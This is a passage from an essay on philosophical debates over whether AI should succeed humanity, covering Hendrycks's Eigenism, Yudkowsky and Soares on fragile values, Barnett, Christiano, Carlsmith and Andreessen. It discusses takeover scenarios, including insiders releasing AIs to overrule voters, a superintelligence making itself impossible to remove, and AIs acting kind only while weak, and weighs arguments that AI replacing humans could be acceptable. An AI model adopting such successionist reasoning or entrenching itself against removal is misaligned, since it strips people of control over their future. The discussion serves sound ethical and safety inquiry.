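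Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has tried to turn this kind of partiality into a formal theory. He explains why in *Suicidal Compassion*, his September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. He argues there against total utilitarianism, which he says could recommend replacing humans if AIs turned out to be utility monsters.

Hendrycks concedes that perhaps no utilitarian at an AI company would endorse human extinction. But if the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control, utilitarians who thought this would lock in a much worse future might be tempted to release AIs capable of overruling the voters. Hendrycks calls this an insider threat, and he wants the government to block it once AI development depends less on individual researchers.

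The logic is sound if the machines are conscious and happy and have to compete with humans for resources. The evidence that anyone would act on it is weaker. Hendrycks relies heavily on the links between senior AI staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, but that movement has put much of its effort into preventing human extinction. Impartiality also can't be rejected just because most people dislike its conclusions, since slave owners disliked what it implied about slavery.

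Some effective altruists took the charge seriously. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on their online forum, called the essay "well-informed" and urged others in the movement to prepare an answer. In November, Connor Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) called for "humanists" to take the lead instead, arguing that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI.

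Hendrycks's own alternative comes with a formula. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should add up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how connected each individual is to the agent:

$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i) \cdot w(i)$$

Here *w* is an individual's wellbeing and *c* is connectedness, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the agent's identity, such as memories, values and relationships, the other individual also carries. An egoist sets *c* to 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it to 1 for everyone. Hendrycks prefers a version in between, in which everyone who carries the same piece of information splits the credit for it. Private memories shared with a spouse therefore count for far more than speaking the same language.

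He applies the formula to whole communities as well. Imagine adding *M* newcomers, whose lives are barely worth living, to a community of *N* flourishing people. The newcomers have only generic things in common with the community, which make up a fraction *g* of its identity. The community's score then changes by about

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{M}{N+M} \cdot g \cdot (w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})$$

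The first fraction never exceeds 1, so even trillions of newcomers can't overwhelm the community by numbers alone. Because the newcomers are less happy than the existing members, the change is negative. Hendrycks offers this as a way to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one full of joy.

Replacing people with machines can count as an improvement, however, if the machines are happier, and *Suicidal Compassion* warns about blissful machines. Suppose people have a wellbeing of 80, and machines trained on human writing carry a fifth of the community's identity. If the machines replaced everyone, the score would go from 80 to a fifth of the machines' wellbeing, so it would rise if the machines were more than five times as happy as people. Hendrycks imagines a machine whose euphoria is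 thousands of times more intense than any human's. He replies that such a machine has no connection to the community, but then its suffering wouldn't count either. An appendix contains a variant meant to forbid sacrificing an irreplaceable person for any gain to others, a protection the basic theory lacks.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) published the fullest reply to the theory, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, before the September essay appeared. The blogger argues that similarity has no moral importance, since nobody deserves more care for sharing your favorite color. If a stranger's child happened to be psychologically more like you than your own, the theory would require you to save the stranger's child. The blogger also argues that parents should help their children for the children's sake, not because the children are partly them. The theory splits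 credit among copies, which implies that it would hardly matter if someone made a million more copies of a man under torture. On Hendrycks's own estimates, each person matters to himself about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger, so one enjoyable meal would be worth more than feeding everyone in India.

Hendrycks calls those estimates illustrative and says the penalty for copies isn't essential to Eigenism. But dropping the penalty would remove the protection against being outnumbered. The objection about parents is more damaging, because the theory explains love as enlarged self-concern.

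Eigenism isn't really a form of human primacy, since an AI with deep ties to a community could count for more than a distant human. Hendrycks accepts this and says permanent human rule is not his goal. He wants developers to give AIs private, shared histories with particular people, so that an AI that harmed those people would lose part of itself. Until AIs have such ties, he would restrict their autonomy.

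### Dying out and being gone

A simpler argument for protecting humans doesn't depend on any theory of species or ties. People now alive have a claim not to be killed, or driven from their homes and livelihoods, to make room for someone happier. A conscious machine could make the same claim. This argument rules out a violent takeover, but it gives no reason to oppose Shiller's gentle version, in which people stop having children.

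Émile Torres distinguishes between going extinct, the process in which people die out, and being extinct, the state that follows, in which there are no more humans. People with what Torres calls an equivalence view think everything bad about extinction lies in the process. People with a further-loss view think the absence of humans is also bad, and possibly much worse than the deaths. If a superintelligence persuaded everyone, with good arguments, to have no children, and humanity died out over 120 years, someone with an equivalence view would have nothing to object to, but someone with a further-loss view would see a tragedy.

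Torres leans toward equivalence, but with the reservation that dying out could bring a despair that other disasters don't. The last generation couldn't comfort each other, as people often do, by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

The claims of living people concern only the process of dying out. Species loyalty also concerns the absence of humans afterwards, because people who are loyal to a group usually want it to outlast them. Special ties are strong for children and grandchildren but weaken over later generations.

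The best-known further-loss argument, Derek Parfit's, doesn't support human primacy. Parfit thought that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only extinction destroys the whole future. But if the value of that future lies in happiness, happy machines could supply it. Defenders of human primacy therefore have to name something that would disappear along with humans. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler mentions singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, and argues that valuing such things partly means wanting them to last. Machines might be able to continue some of these, but it is hard to see how family celebrations could continue without families.

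Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order. Those who did were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second and third meant that they found extinction uniquely bad. Other versions of the question replaced people with zebras or death with sterility, asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, or described a long and wonderful future for survivors.

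| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 participants. The American and student samples were replications of the British study, and most of the pattern recurred, though the effect of sterility among Americans fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to neglect the long-term future unless someone brings it up.

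The basic version may understate how much people care about humanity's survival. Someone who thought that losing the future was as bad as half the world's population dying would still choose the first difference, because 80 is more than 20 + 50. None of the versions mentioned AI successors, so the results can't show whether people would accept a flourishing machine civilization as a substitute.

In the 2019 paper, 78% of a separate sample of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. Later surveys found smaller majorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked about extinction within the next 100 years, and 69% and 66% of two American samples and 70% of a Chinese one said it would be bad. Between 7% and 9% said it would be good. They didn't repeat the three-outcome comparison, but they asked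 for reasons. The most popular were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died, and only the last of these is about the process of dying out.

### Why survival may not be enough

An AI that kept everyone alive and comfortable for generations would prevent both the process of human extinction and the absence of people afterward. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) thinks such a future could still be closer to dystopia than utopia. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there regarded permanent rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Someone building AI at a large laboratory told her it wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying.

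Some people want humans to stay in control even if an AI could be shown to be aligned. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, as saying that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they might as well ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". She doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, but her deeper objection is that people would be living in "a civilisation whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She can't see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have consented. She also sees no good answer to the question of how people would remain useful to one another.

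The arrangement closely resembles the one Williams's aliens proposed, except that people would have built their own managers. One objection is that most people already have little say over the direction of civilization. One vote rarely decides an election, and billions of people live under governments they can't remove. A benevolent AI might leave many people freer in their daily lives than they are now. A defender of self-determination can answer that even the powerless can hope to change institutions that humans run, but would lose that hope if nobody could ever overrule the AI.

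A free vote for such a handover is a harder case. Blocking the handover would override the voters' choice, but allowing it would bind descendants who had no vote. Most of this difficulty would go away if people could take power back later, but a superintelligence could easily make itself so indispensable that they could not in practice use their right to remove it.

### Uploaded and altered humans

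Anyone who puts humans first has to decide who counts as human. Williams uses "human being" to mean an animal of the human species. By that definition, a copy of someone's mind running on a computer wouldn't count, however much it remembered, while a person with extensive genetic changes would count until the changes amounted to a new species.

The answer is different if the argument rests on special ties, because parents would hardly stop caring about a daughter who had uploaded her mind. Whether uploading violates living people's claim not to be killed depends on whether the upload really is the daughter. If it is only a copy, and the scan destroyed her brain, then uploading killed her. Hendrycks thinks survival is a matter of degree. An upload that kept her memories, values and relationships would carry on much of who she was, whereas overwriting them would leave something like a stranger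 in her body. He treats uploading as a backup for biological life, not a replacement.

People who care most about self-determination might not find uploads reassuring. If an uploaded mind ran a thousand times faster than everyone else and governed them, ordinary humans would have about as little control as they would under an AI.

Gradual change poses the greatest difficulty for the view that human beings come first. Each generation might alter its children slightly, until after twenty generations their descendants are as unlike us as any machine. Defenders of human primacy who value biology have to explain why a genome deserves such loyalty, while those who value character and culture face the objection that a machine that grew up among people might have those too. They can reply that people are loyal to families and nations without strictly defining them, even though their membership changes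 over time. On that view, humanity could change a great deal, and might even come to include some machines, as long as its existing members agreed and those who preferred to stay as they were could do so safely.

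## The view that all minds count and unaligned AI would still be a catastrophe

Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence would be glad to share the universe with machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Nate Soares is its president. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* with "We do!" Unlike Musk, who prefers humans, they say they care about the welfare of any mind, even one that runs on transistors and wants nothing that people want. They call this outlook cosmopolitan, meaning that it welcomes minds and ways of life very different from their own.

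Yudkowsky and Soares support most technology and think humanity should build superintelligence someday. They consider a future locked into 21st-century values dystopian, and they would feel betrayed if people made machines that could think and feel and then enslaved them. The charge of speciesism therefore doesn't fit them. They oppose building superintelligence soon because they expect it to kill everyone and leave the galaxies "empty and lifeless" afterward. They consider human extinction a tragedy in itself. But if they are also right that the galaxies would be lifeless, successionists who hope for happy machines would be disappointed too.

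### Why losing one value might ruin the rest

Yudkowsky gave the main reason for this expectation in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that any future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain "almost nothing of worth". He didn't require a good future to be full of humans, and said that if things went well, the galaxy would hold strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thought such a future would happen only if whoever shaped it wanted something like it.

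He argues that what people value has many parts, and that losing just one can make the others worthless. He imagines a mind with nearly all of humanity's values except boredom. It finds the best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has, so it spends eternity enjoying illusions. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them.

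To illustrate fragility, suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI supplies nine in full and leaves one out. The future is worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. Yudkowsky thinks several ingredients, though not all, work more like factors in a product.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not find endless repetition stupid, because it needs to explore only until it has found the best option available. A diner who wanted nothing but the best possible meal would try restaurants until further searching wasn't worth the trouble, and then order the same dish forever. People would get tired of the dish, which Yudkowsky considers a quirk of human evolution. His argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

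Part of the objection still holds. The universe is full of surprises, so an AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep learning and to keep its beliefs accurate. Even a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with a worthless goal, might do physics for a very long time to make more paperclips. But it would stop once physics no longer helped, and it might never enjoy it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more serious difficulty in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays on how beings with different values should treat one another, which he began publishing in January 2024. In the fifth essay, he looks for a general argument behind Yudkowsky's examples. The best he finds is that two standards can agree in ordinary cases but disagree when someone pushes one of them to the extreme. For instance, more sleep usually makes tired people feel better,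 but maximizing their sleep would mean putting them in a coma. An AI with slightly wrong values might likewise act well in familiar situations but terribly once it could rearrange galaxies.

Carlsmith points out that this argument, as stated, applies however small the difference in values is, so it applies to people as well. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with lives spent in a machine that supplied perfect illusions. By the standard of Yudkowsky's examples, those friends would ruin the future too. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, agree about most everyday choices. But if they controlled the universe, the former would fill it with bliss, while the latter might prefer it empty.

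Carlsmith says nobody has defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, small differences in values don't always ruin the future, and an AI that came close to human values might also produce a good one. His criticism weakens the general claim that value is fragile, but it has much less force against Yudkowsky's example of a future without consciousness, which most people would agree is worth little however well the rest turned out.

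Yudkowsky has also proposed a much less demanding test. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he wrote that if an alien species had evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness, "we might even want to be friends". He called any such list a fool's errand, but an AI could more plausibly acquire these three qualities than a detailed inheritance of human morality.

### Why an AI might not care about other minds

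An impartial person may hope that a superintelligence would be impartial too. Soares argued against this in his 2023 essay "Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free". In one of its parables, people travelling among the stars meet the drones of an Ant Queen. The drones politely explain that they would like to kill the travellers and use their bodies, but are offering to trade because the travellers are too powerful. When the people suggest that all sentient beings naturally respect one another, the drones reply that only humans think so.

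The queen is sentient and intelligent, and the travellers wish her well, but none of this makes her wish them well. Soares concludes that concern for all minds is itself one of humanity's values, which an AI would have to acquire from somewhere. He needs an AI to share his wish that everyone should have ice cream they like, and he thinks people often mistake this for a request that it share his own taste for vanilla.

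In another of his parables, reprinted in If Anyone Builds It, an engineer expects an AI's goals to be complex and is reassured because he values complexity. The AI kills everyone, along with the children of young alien civilizations, and uses the galaxies to stage puppet shows. No two shows are alike, but they have no audience, and the AI feels nothing. The story is aimed at people who would welcome any sufficiently complex or intelligent future. It also addresses the objection that paperclips are too silly a goal to take seriously, since the puppets are roughly human in shape and the AI's drives come from its training.

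Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to the paradox of tolerance, the problem that a tolerant society may not survive if it tolerates people who would destroy it. Someone who wants a future with many kinds of minds can't give absolute power to one that would prevent the others from existing. They allow that a diverse civilization with safeguards might someday choose to include a few minds that care nothing for variety or sentience.

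### Barnett's demand for proof

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, published the fullest objection in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He notes that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind, but an AI that killed everyone would probably build one. A total utilitarian would therefore compare two civilizations, one run by humans with aligned AI and one run by unaligned AI. The second is worse only if it would contain less consciousness or less happiness. Barnett says people must prove this instead of assuming it, and he examines two arguments for it.

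The first is that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. Barnett suspects that this idea comes largely from the paperclip maximizer. He sees no contradiction in a civilization of conscious paperclip makers who enjoy their work. People get satisfaction from owning luxury watches, and he finds the desire for a watch no nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip. He adds that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different animals, it is probably not very rare. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a computer might process information in the same way a brain does.

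His best point is that developers would probably train aligned and unaligned AIs in much the same way, beginning with huge amounts of human writing. Whatever makes one conscious would then probably make the other conscious too. Both would also learn human ideas about what is worth having, so an unaligned AI's goals might resemble human goals without matching them.

The second argument is that aligned AIs would be more inclined to create conscious beings, because some humans want more happy minds to exist. Barnett finds this more plausible but still weak. Few people are total utilitarians. People are having fewer children, and they mostly create other conscious beings for purposes such as meat. Most people also want to preserve wild habitats, where a utilitarian might prefer to build data centers that run vast numbers of happy AIs. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their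 wealth on themselves and their families. Any conscious machines would then be a by-product of the economy, and he sees no reason to think human consumption would produce more of them than AI consumption.

He concludes that, on utilitarian grounds, alignment could be good or bad and is plausibly about neutral. He still thinks it is clearly good for people alive today, because an unaligned AI might kill them.

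Barnett's first reply works well against anyone who assumes that unaligned AIs would be unconscious, but less well against Yudkowsky and Soares, who say only that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be conscious. Their case depends mainly on the second argument, that even a conscious superintelligence probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

Barnett may underestimate how much a few altruists could achieve. Suppose people with aligned AI devoted only 1% of their resources to creating good lives, and that deliberate effort produced 1,000 times as much wellbeing per unit of resources as chance did. That 1% would create about ten times as much wellbeing as the remaining 99%, so human selfishness would hardly matter as long as the altruists kept their share. Barnett can reply that unaligned AIs would include altruists too, since they would have learned from human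 writing, and he thinks they might even be more utilitarian than people. But learning what people value doesn't make an AI value it, as Barnett acknowledges.

Barnett returned to the question of who bears the burden of proof in 2025, in *The standard case for delaying AI*. One reader objected that he had given no evidence that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that it could turn out far better or far worse, so people should suspend judgment. But such uncertainty favors keeping the choice open, just as uncertainty about machine consciousness does, because people with aligned AI could still hand over the galaxies later. Barnett had already replied to this argument in the discussion of his 2024 essay, saying that it arbitrarily favors human values and that today's humans will be replaced by their descendants anyway. The value of keeping the choice open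 depends on whether people would use it well, but even a modest chance that they would is worth something when the alternative is just as uncertain and can't be reversed.

### Christiano on good successors

Paul Christiano, who now sees a high risk of AI takeover, takes a position between Barnett's and Yudkowsky's. In a 2018 post, "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?", he asked which AIs people could be happy for even if the AIs had their own goals. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, such an AI must produce a future at least 90% as good as the aligned one.

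He was very unsure how many AIs would qualify. He guessed that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, though he thought further reflection could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%. He considered alignment by far the most likely route to a good future, partly because it would give people time to work out what they wanted.

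Christiano distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient from whether it wants good things, two questions that Barnett's argument tends to merge. A conscious AI could deserve kindness and still make terrible use of a galaxy, just as a person can. In the discussion below the post, he added that an AI's preferences matter far more for the long-term future than its experiences do. If an AI wanted some kind of object to exist and those objects happened to be conscious, their lives probably wouldn't be very good, because nobody would be trying to make them good.

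Barnett quotes Christiano as saying that people who are happy with whatever their AI descendants do are thinking of AIs as children. Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing its equivalent of profit. Barnett answers that AIs trained on human writing would have less arbitrary goals. PepsiCo is an awkward case for that reply, because humans created it and staff it, and it still pursues profit.

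Christiano's example of a possible good successor is deliberately far-fetched. People would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and let them take over. Nobody would have aligned these beings with humanity, but people could apply a version of the golden rule, handing over control only after checking that the beings would do the same for others. Simulating evolution might also mean simulating hundreds of millions of years of animals eating one another, which should trouble anyone who thinks all minds count.

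People who expect AI to end up misaligned also disagree about how much value the resulting world would have. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked whether a world created by such an AI "rounds to zero". One reply ranked that world well above a universe whose distant resources nobody ever used. It ranked it somewhat below a universe in which no civilization from Earth reached space, because aliens might then make better use of the same galaxies. On that view, an AI that spread through space could be worse than an asteroid that ended civilization on Earth, even if the AI's own civilization had some value.

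### Alexander and Carlsmith on force

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he at first thought Page and Musk had irreconcilable values, then found he could take either side depending on how he pictured the AIs. In his hopeful story, AIs resemble the robots of *Star Wars*. They settle the galaxy, argue about politics and make art that humans can't follow, while humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In his grim story, an unconscious paperclip maximizer kills everyone and destroys all records of human history for their atoms. He expects an outcome between these two.

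He would want a successor to have consciousness, separate individuals, and an interest in art, science and philosophy. He worries that AIs might lack each of these. Consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, which AIs don't have. Millions of copies of one AI might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Any AI would have practical reasons to study physics, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed.

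Alexander would still be uneasy if a successor with all these qualities took over by force. He imagines conscious aliens, more advanced than humans, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and he bets that even Page would want to fight them off. He thinks calling this speciesism would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In both cases, the victims are defending their rights to life, liberty and property. Because this argument appeals to the claims of living people, it is compatible with humans disappearing peacefully, as they do in Alexander's hopeful story.

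*Being nicer than Clippy*, the sixth essay in Carlsmith's series, develops a similar distinction. (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer.) People who fear unaligned AI usually worry that it will kill people, steal from them and overthrow governments, and also that its values will shape the future. Carlsmith separates these worries by imagining humans who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend their spare money on paperclips and stack boxes of them in their yards. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors, because having odd values doesn't by itself give others the right to use force against you.

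Carlsmith also observes that a utilitarian with enough power would have the same reason as a paperclip maximizer to take people apart, because their atoms could support more happiness in another form. He thinks decent people, unlike both, give some weight to what others want, even when they find it pointless. They would leave a civilization of peaceful paperclip makers mostly alone, though they might intervene to stop torture.

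Tolerance of this kind is easy while paperclip lovers are a small minority. If they worked harder and saved more than everyone else, they might eventually buy most of the galaxy legally and fill it with paperclips. Carlsmith accepts that niceness and respect for boundaries aren't enough to ensure a good future. In the opening essay of the series, he discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved the bears he lived among but was eaten by one.

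### One principle, opposite conclusions

Two hypothetical researchers judge a future only by how well the minds in it live, whatever those minds are made of. Both give a score of 100 to the future that humans would build with aligned AI. They give 200 to a conscious AI civilization that cared about its members, because it could support more and happier lives, and 0 to an unconscious one. The first researcher thinks an unaligned superintelligence has an 80% chance of building the conscious, caring civilization, so she expects a score of 160 and welcomes succession. The second puts the chance at 2%, so he expects a score of 4 and regards succession as an almost total loss.

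Each would reach the other's conclusion if they swapped forecasts. Musk wouldn't change sides, because by his own description in court he puts humans first. Sutton wouldn't either if he values intelligence for its own sake, since he could then welcome a brilliant civilization that has no experiences.

People's actual positions rarely divide this neatly. Yudkowsky, Soares and Alexander would all object to AIs killing everyone alive, even if the AIs went on to flourish. Faggella, who insists on a conscious successor and dislikes the current race to build AI, may be closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than Musk is.

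### What evidence would change their minds

Proof that an AI was conscious would matter a great deal to Alexander and Faggella, but it should barely change the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, who already allow for that possibility. To change their minds, they would need evidence about the AI's goals. Kind talk is little evidence of kind goals, because training rewards it, and the Ant Queen's drones were polite while they were weak. Stronger evidence would be that AIs trained in many different ways kept caring about other minds in situations far from their training, including ones where they believed nobody could stop them. That would suggest that concern for others is easier to acquire than Soares thinks. If small changes in training often removed that concern, his case would be stronger.

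Successionists who care about happiness should change their minds if researchers found that consciousness depends on something in living brains that chips lack. The octopus can't settle whether it does, because its nervous system, like ours, is made of living cells, and neither can surveys of who thinks AIs may be moral patients. Such a discovery would affect Barnett's comparison less than one might expect, since it would apply to aligned AIs too, and people who stayed in control would still be conscious. A preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy desires whether or not anyone feels anything, might not change their mind at all.

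Evidence that AIs would suffer could reverse the welfare argument. Pain evolved because it guides behavior, and a superintelligence that didn't care about suffering might build billions of worker programs that felt pain if that made them more useful. That future would contain conscious minds and still be worse than an empty one. Barnett's happy paperclip makers and these miserable workers are equally speculative, so researchers would have to find out both whether AIs can have experiences and whether those experiences would be good.

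Gathering this evidence could itself do harm. To learn what an AI would do with power, researchers have to deceive it, alter it and run it again, which would be unacceptable to do to a person without consent. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. People who care only about humans can ignore the mistreatment, but Yudkowsky and Soares think all minds count, so they have another reason not to build such minds yet.

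## The view that technological progress should not be delayed

People who prize technological progress think that lives will be lost if we hold off on building such minds. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known statement of this view, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. Andreessen (2023) declared that "everything good is downstream of growth" and reasoned that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he argued, only technology can sustain growth in the long run.

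The manifesto opens with a comparison by the writer Marian Tupy. Someone from Sumer in 4000 BC would have recognized most of what people had in England at the Norman Conquest, 5,000 years later, but living standards have risen sharply since the 18th century. Andreessen credits technology with this, citing vaccines and the Green Revolution's relief of starvation. He expects AI to do as much for medicine, and to prevent deaths from car crashes and friendly fire. He concludes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

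Andreessen is right about the history, at least in outline. He also cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. If AI follows that pattern, ordinary people would lose much more from a delay than AI companies would. Andreessen invests in technology for a living, which is a good reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it.

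Andreessen's use of the word "murder" is harder to defend, because most people distinguish killing from failing to save. They might accuse a factory owner who knowingly poisons a river of murder, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure. A writer for Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. Andreessen has a fair answer to the first question, since a pause on general-purpose AI would also hold back the doctors and biologists who use it.

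Opponents of a pause reply that a government ban is closer to holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation, and nothing like a surgeon retiring. That comparison works if the operation endangers only the patient. If it had a real chance of killing everyone in the hospital, stopping the surgeon could be right. Calling delay murder assumes that AI poses no comparable risk, but whether it does is a question of forecasting.

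### Good results, good in itself, or unstoppable

People who oppose delay often conflate three claims: that progress is good because of its results, that it is good in itself, and that nobody can stop it.

If progress is good for its results, then the benefits lost to delay must be weighed against the risk of catastrophe. The size of those benefits depends on what AI will do, and the history of technology gives some reason to expect good things. But every earlier technology left survivors who could correct its mistakes. People cleaned up smog and acid rain, for example, years after the damage had begun. Nobody could clean up after a superintelligence that had killed everyone, so the record is weak evidence about this danger. Andreessen's answer is that people "will always be the masters of technology". This is a prediction, though it reads like a value in his list of things he believes in,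 and it is the prediction that people who fear superintelligence reject.

Andreessen also loves progress for its own sake. He calls advancing technology one of the most virtuous things people can do, and he praises adventure, greatness and "leaps into the unknown". Someone who shares these feelings would regret a pause even if it harmed nobody's health. The feelings can also make a person willing to run a larger risk of catastrophe, although they have no bearing on how likely one is.

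A love of technological progress can turn into successionism only if a person values progress for its own sake, rather than for its benefits to people. Andreessen wants those benefits. He thinks the human population could easily reach 50 billion and then keep growing as we settle other planets, and he describes the combination of technology and markets as perhaps the most pro-human thing there is. By that standard, an AI that wiped out humanity would be a disaster. Yet the first name on his list of "patron saints" is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, who professes no particular loyalty to biological life. If discoveries are valuable no matter who makes them, machines could keep making valuable ones after humans were gone.

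The claim that nobody can stop AI is about what is possible and makes no value judgment. Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize defended it in a 2025 post, "The future of AI is already written", which compares the course of technology to water running down into a valley. Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, writes in *Technocalvinism* that their message is that you can't beat them, so you might as well join them. Drago rejects this and thinks people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

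If Mechanize is right that nobody can delay AI, arguing about whether to delay it is pointless, but a delay that can't happen also can't kill anyone. To object both that delay is futile and that it would kill people, an opponent has to claim something narrower, for instance that one country could pause but the world couldn't. The country that paused would then lose lives and gain very little safety. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, and a reason to seek an agreement that covers everyone.

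The pace of AI progress seems to depend partly on what people decide. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August 2026, Siegler (2026) compared the leading companies to racing drivers who had slowed down behind a safety car. They had no formal agreement to slow down, though the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them. The lull of a few weeks was far from a lasting pause and may have had other causes. But even if people will eventually invent everything they can, humanity's prospects would be much better if reliable methods of controlling superintelligence arrived before superintelligence did.

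### Barnett's charge that the case for delay isn't utilitarian

Many effective altruists believe that simple utilitarian reasoning supports delaying AI. In a 2025 essay on the standard case for delay, Barnett argues that they are mistaken about their own reasons. He reconstructs their argument roughly as follows.

1. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while faster progress would only bring a good future forward a little. Even a tiny reduction in the risk is therefore worth far more than speed.
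2. Advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe, and delaying it would give people time to make it safer.
3. So people should delay AI, because whatever the living lose by waiting is negligible in comparison.

Barnett thinks the first step works for asteroids but not for AI, because AIs that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilization. He infers that people who still regard this outcome as the loss of nearly everything must attach special importance to the human species as a category. He likens them to nationalists who care more about their nation's survival than about the people who live in it.

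His concern for people alive now brings him close to the person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by their effects on particular people. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity could probably also transform medicine and perhaps cure aging. In the discussion below his essay, he noted that about 63 million people die every year, so if AI were delayed by decades, these advances would come too late for a large share of those alive today. He had already considered three moral outlooks in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. A long delay seemed clearly beneficial under only one of them, which prizes the survival of the species, and he found that outlook uncompelling.

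Barnett is right that the first step has a gap, since it needs the further premise that a civilization of AIs would be worth much less than a human one. He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for this premise but says he has seen few if any rigorous attempts. Yudkowsky's essay on the fragility of value and Soares's parable of the Ant Queen are both attempts, whether or not they are rigorous. Barnett's criticism therefore applies to people who leave out the premise, and it does not settle whether delay is right.

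Some readers accepted the charge but didn't consider it a problem. One said he was happy to base the case for caution on the common-sense belief that human extinction would be terrible, since he didn't fully trust utilitarianism in extreme situations. Barnett agreed that his argument has no force against non-utilitarians.

Another reader argued that people alive today have inherited obligations to the generations before and after them, and have no right to trade away their descendants' influence to machines. The reader also expected children to share most of their parents' values, and AIs to share far fewer. Barnett suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see how they sound. They do sound parochial, but the comparison assumes that AIs would differ from humans only as people on different continents differ from each other. People on every continent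 can at least feel pain and recognize it in others, which AIs might not be able to do.

Barnett also offered a thought experiment with two scenarios. In the first, everyone alive gets another 100 years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a completely new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to prefer the first, and he is probably right. But the first is so much better for the living that preferring it shows only that people wouldn't sacrifice everything for the species. A fairer test would give the living the same 100 good years in both scenarios and change only who came afterward.

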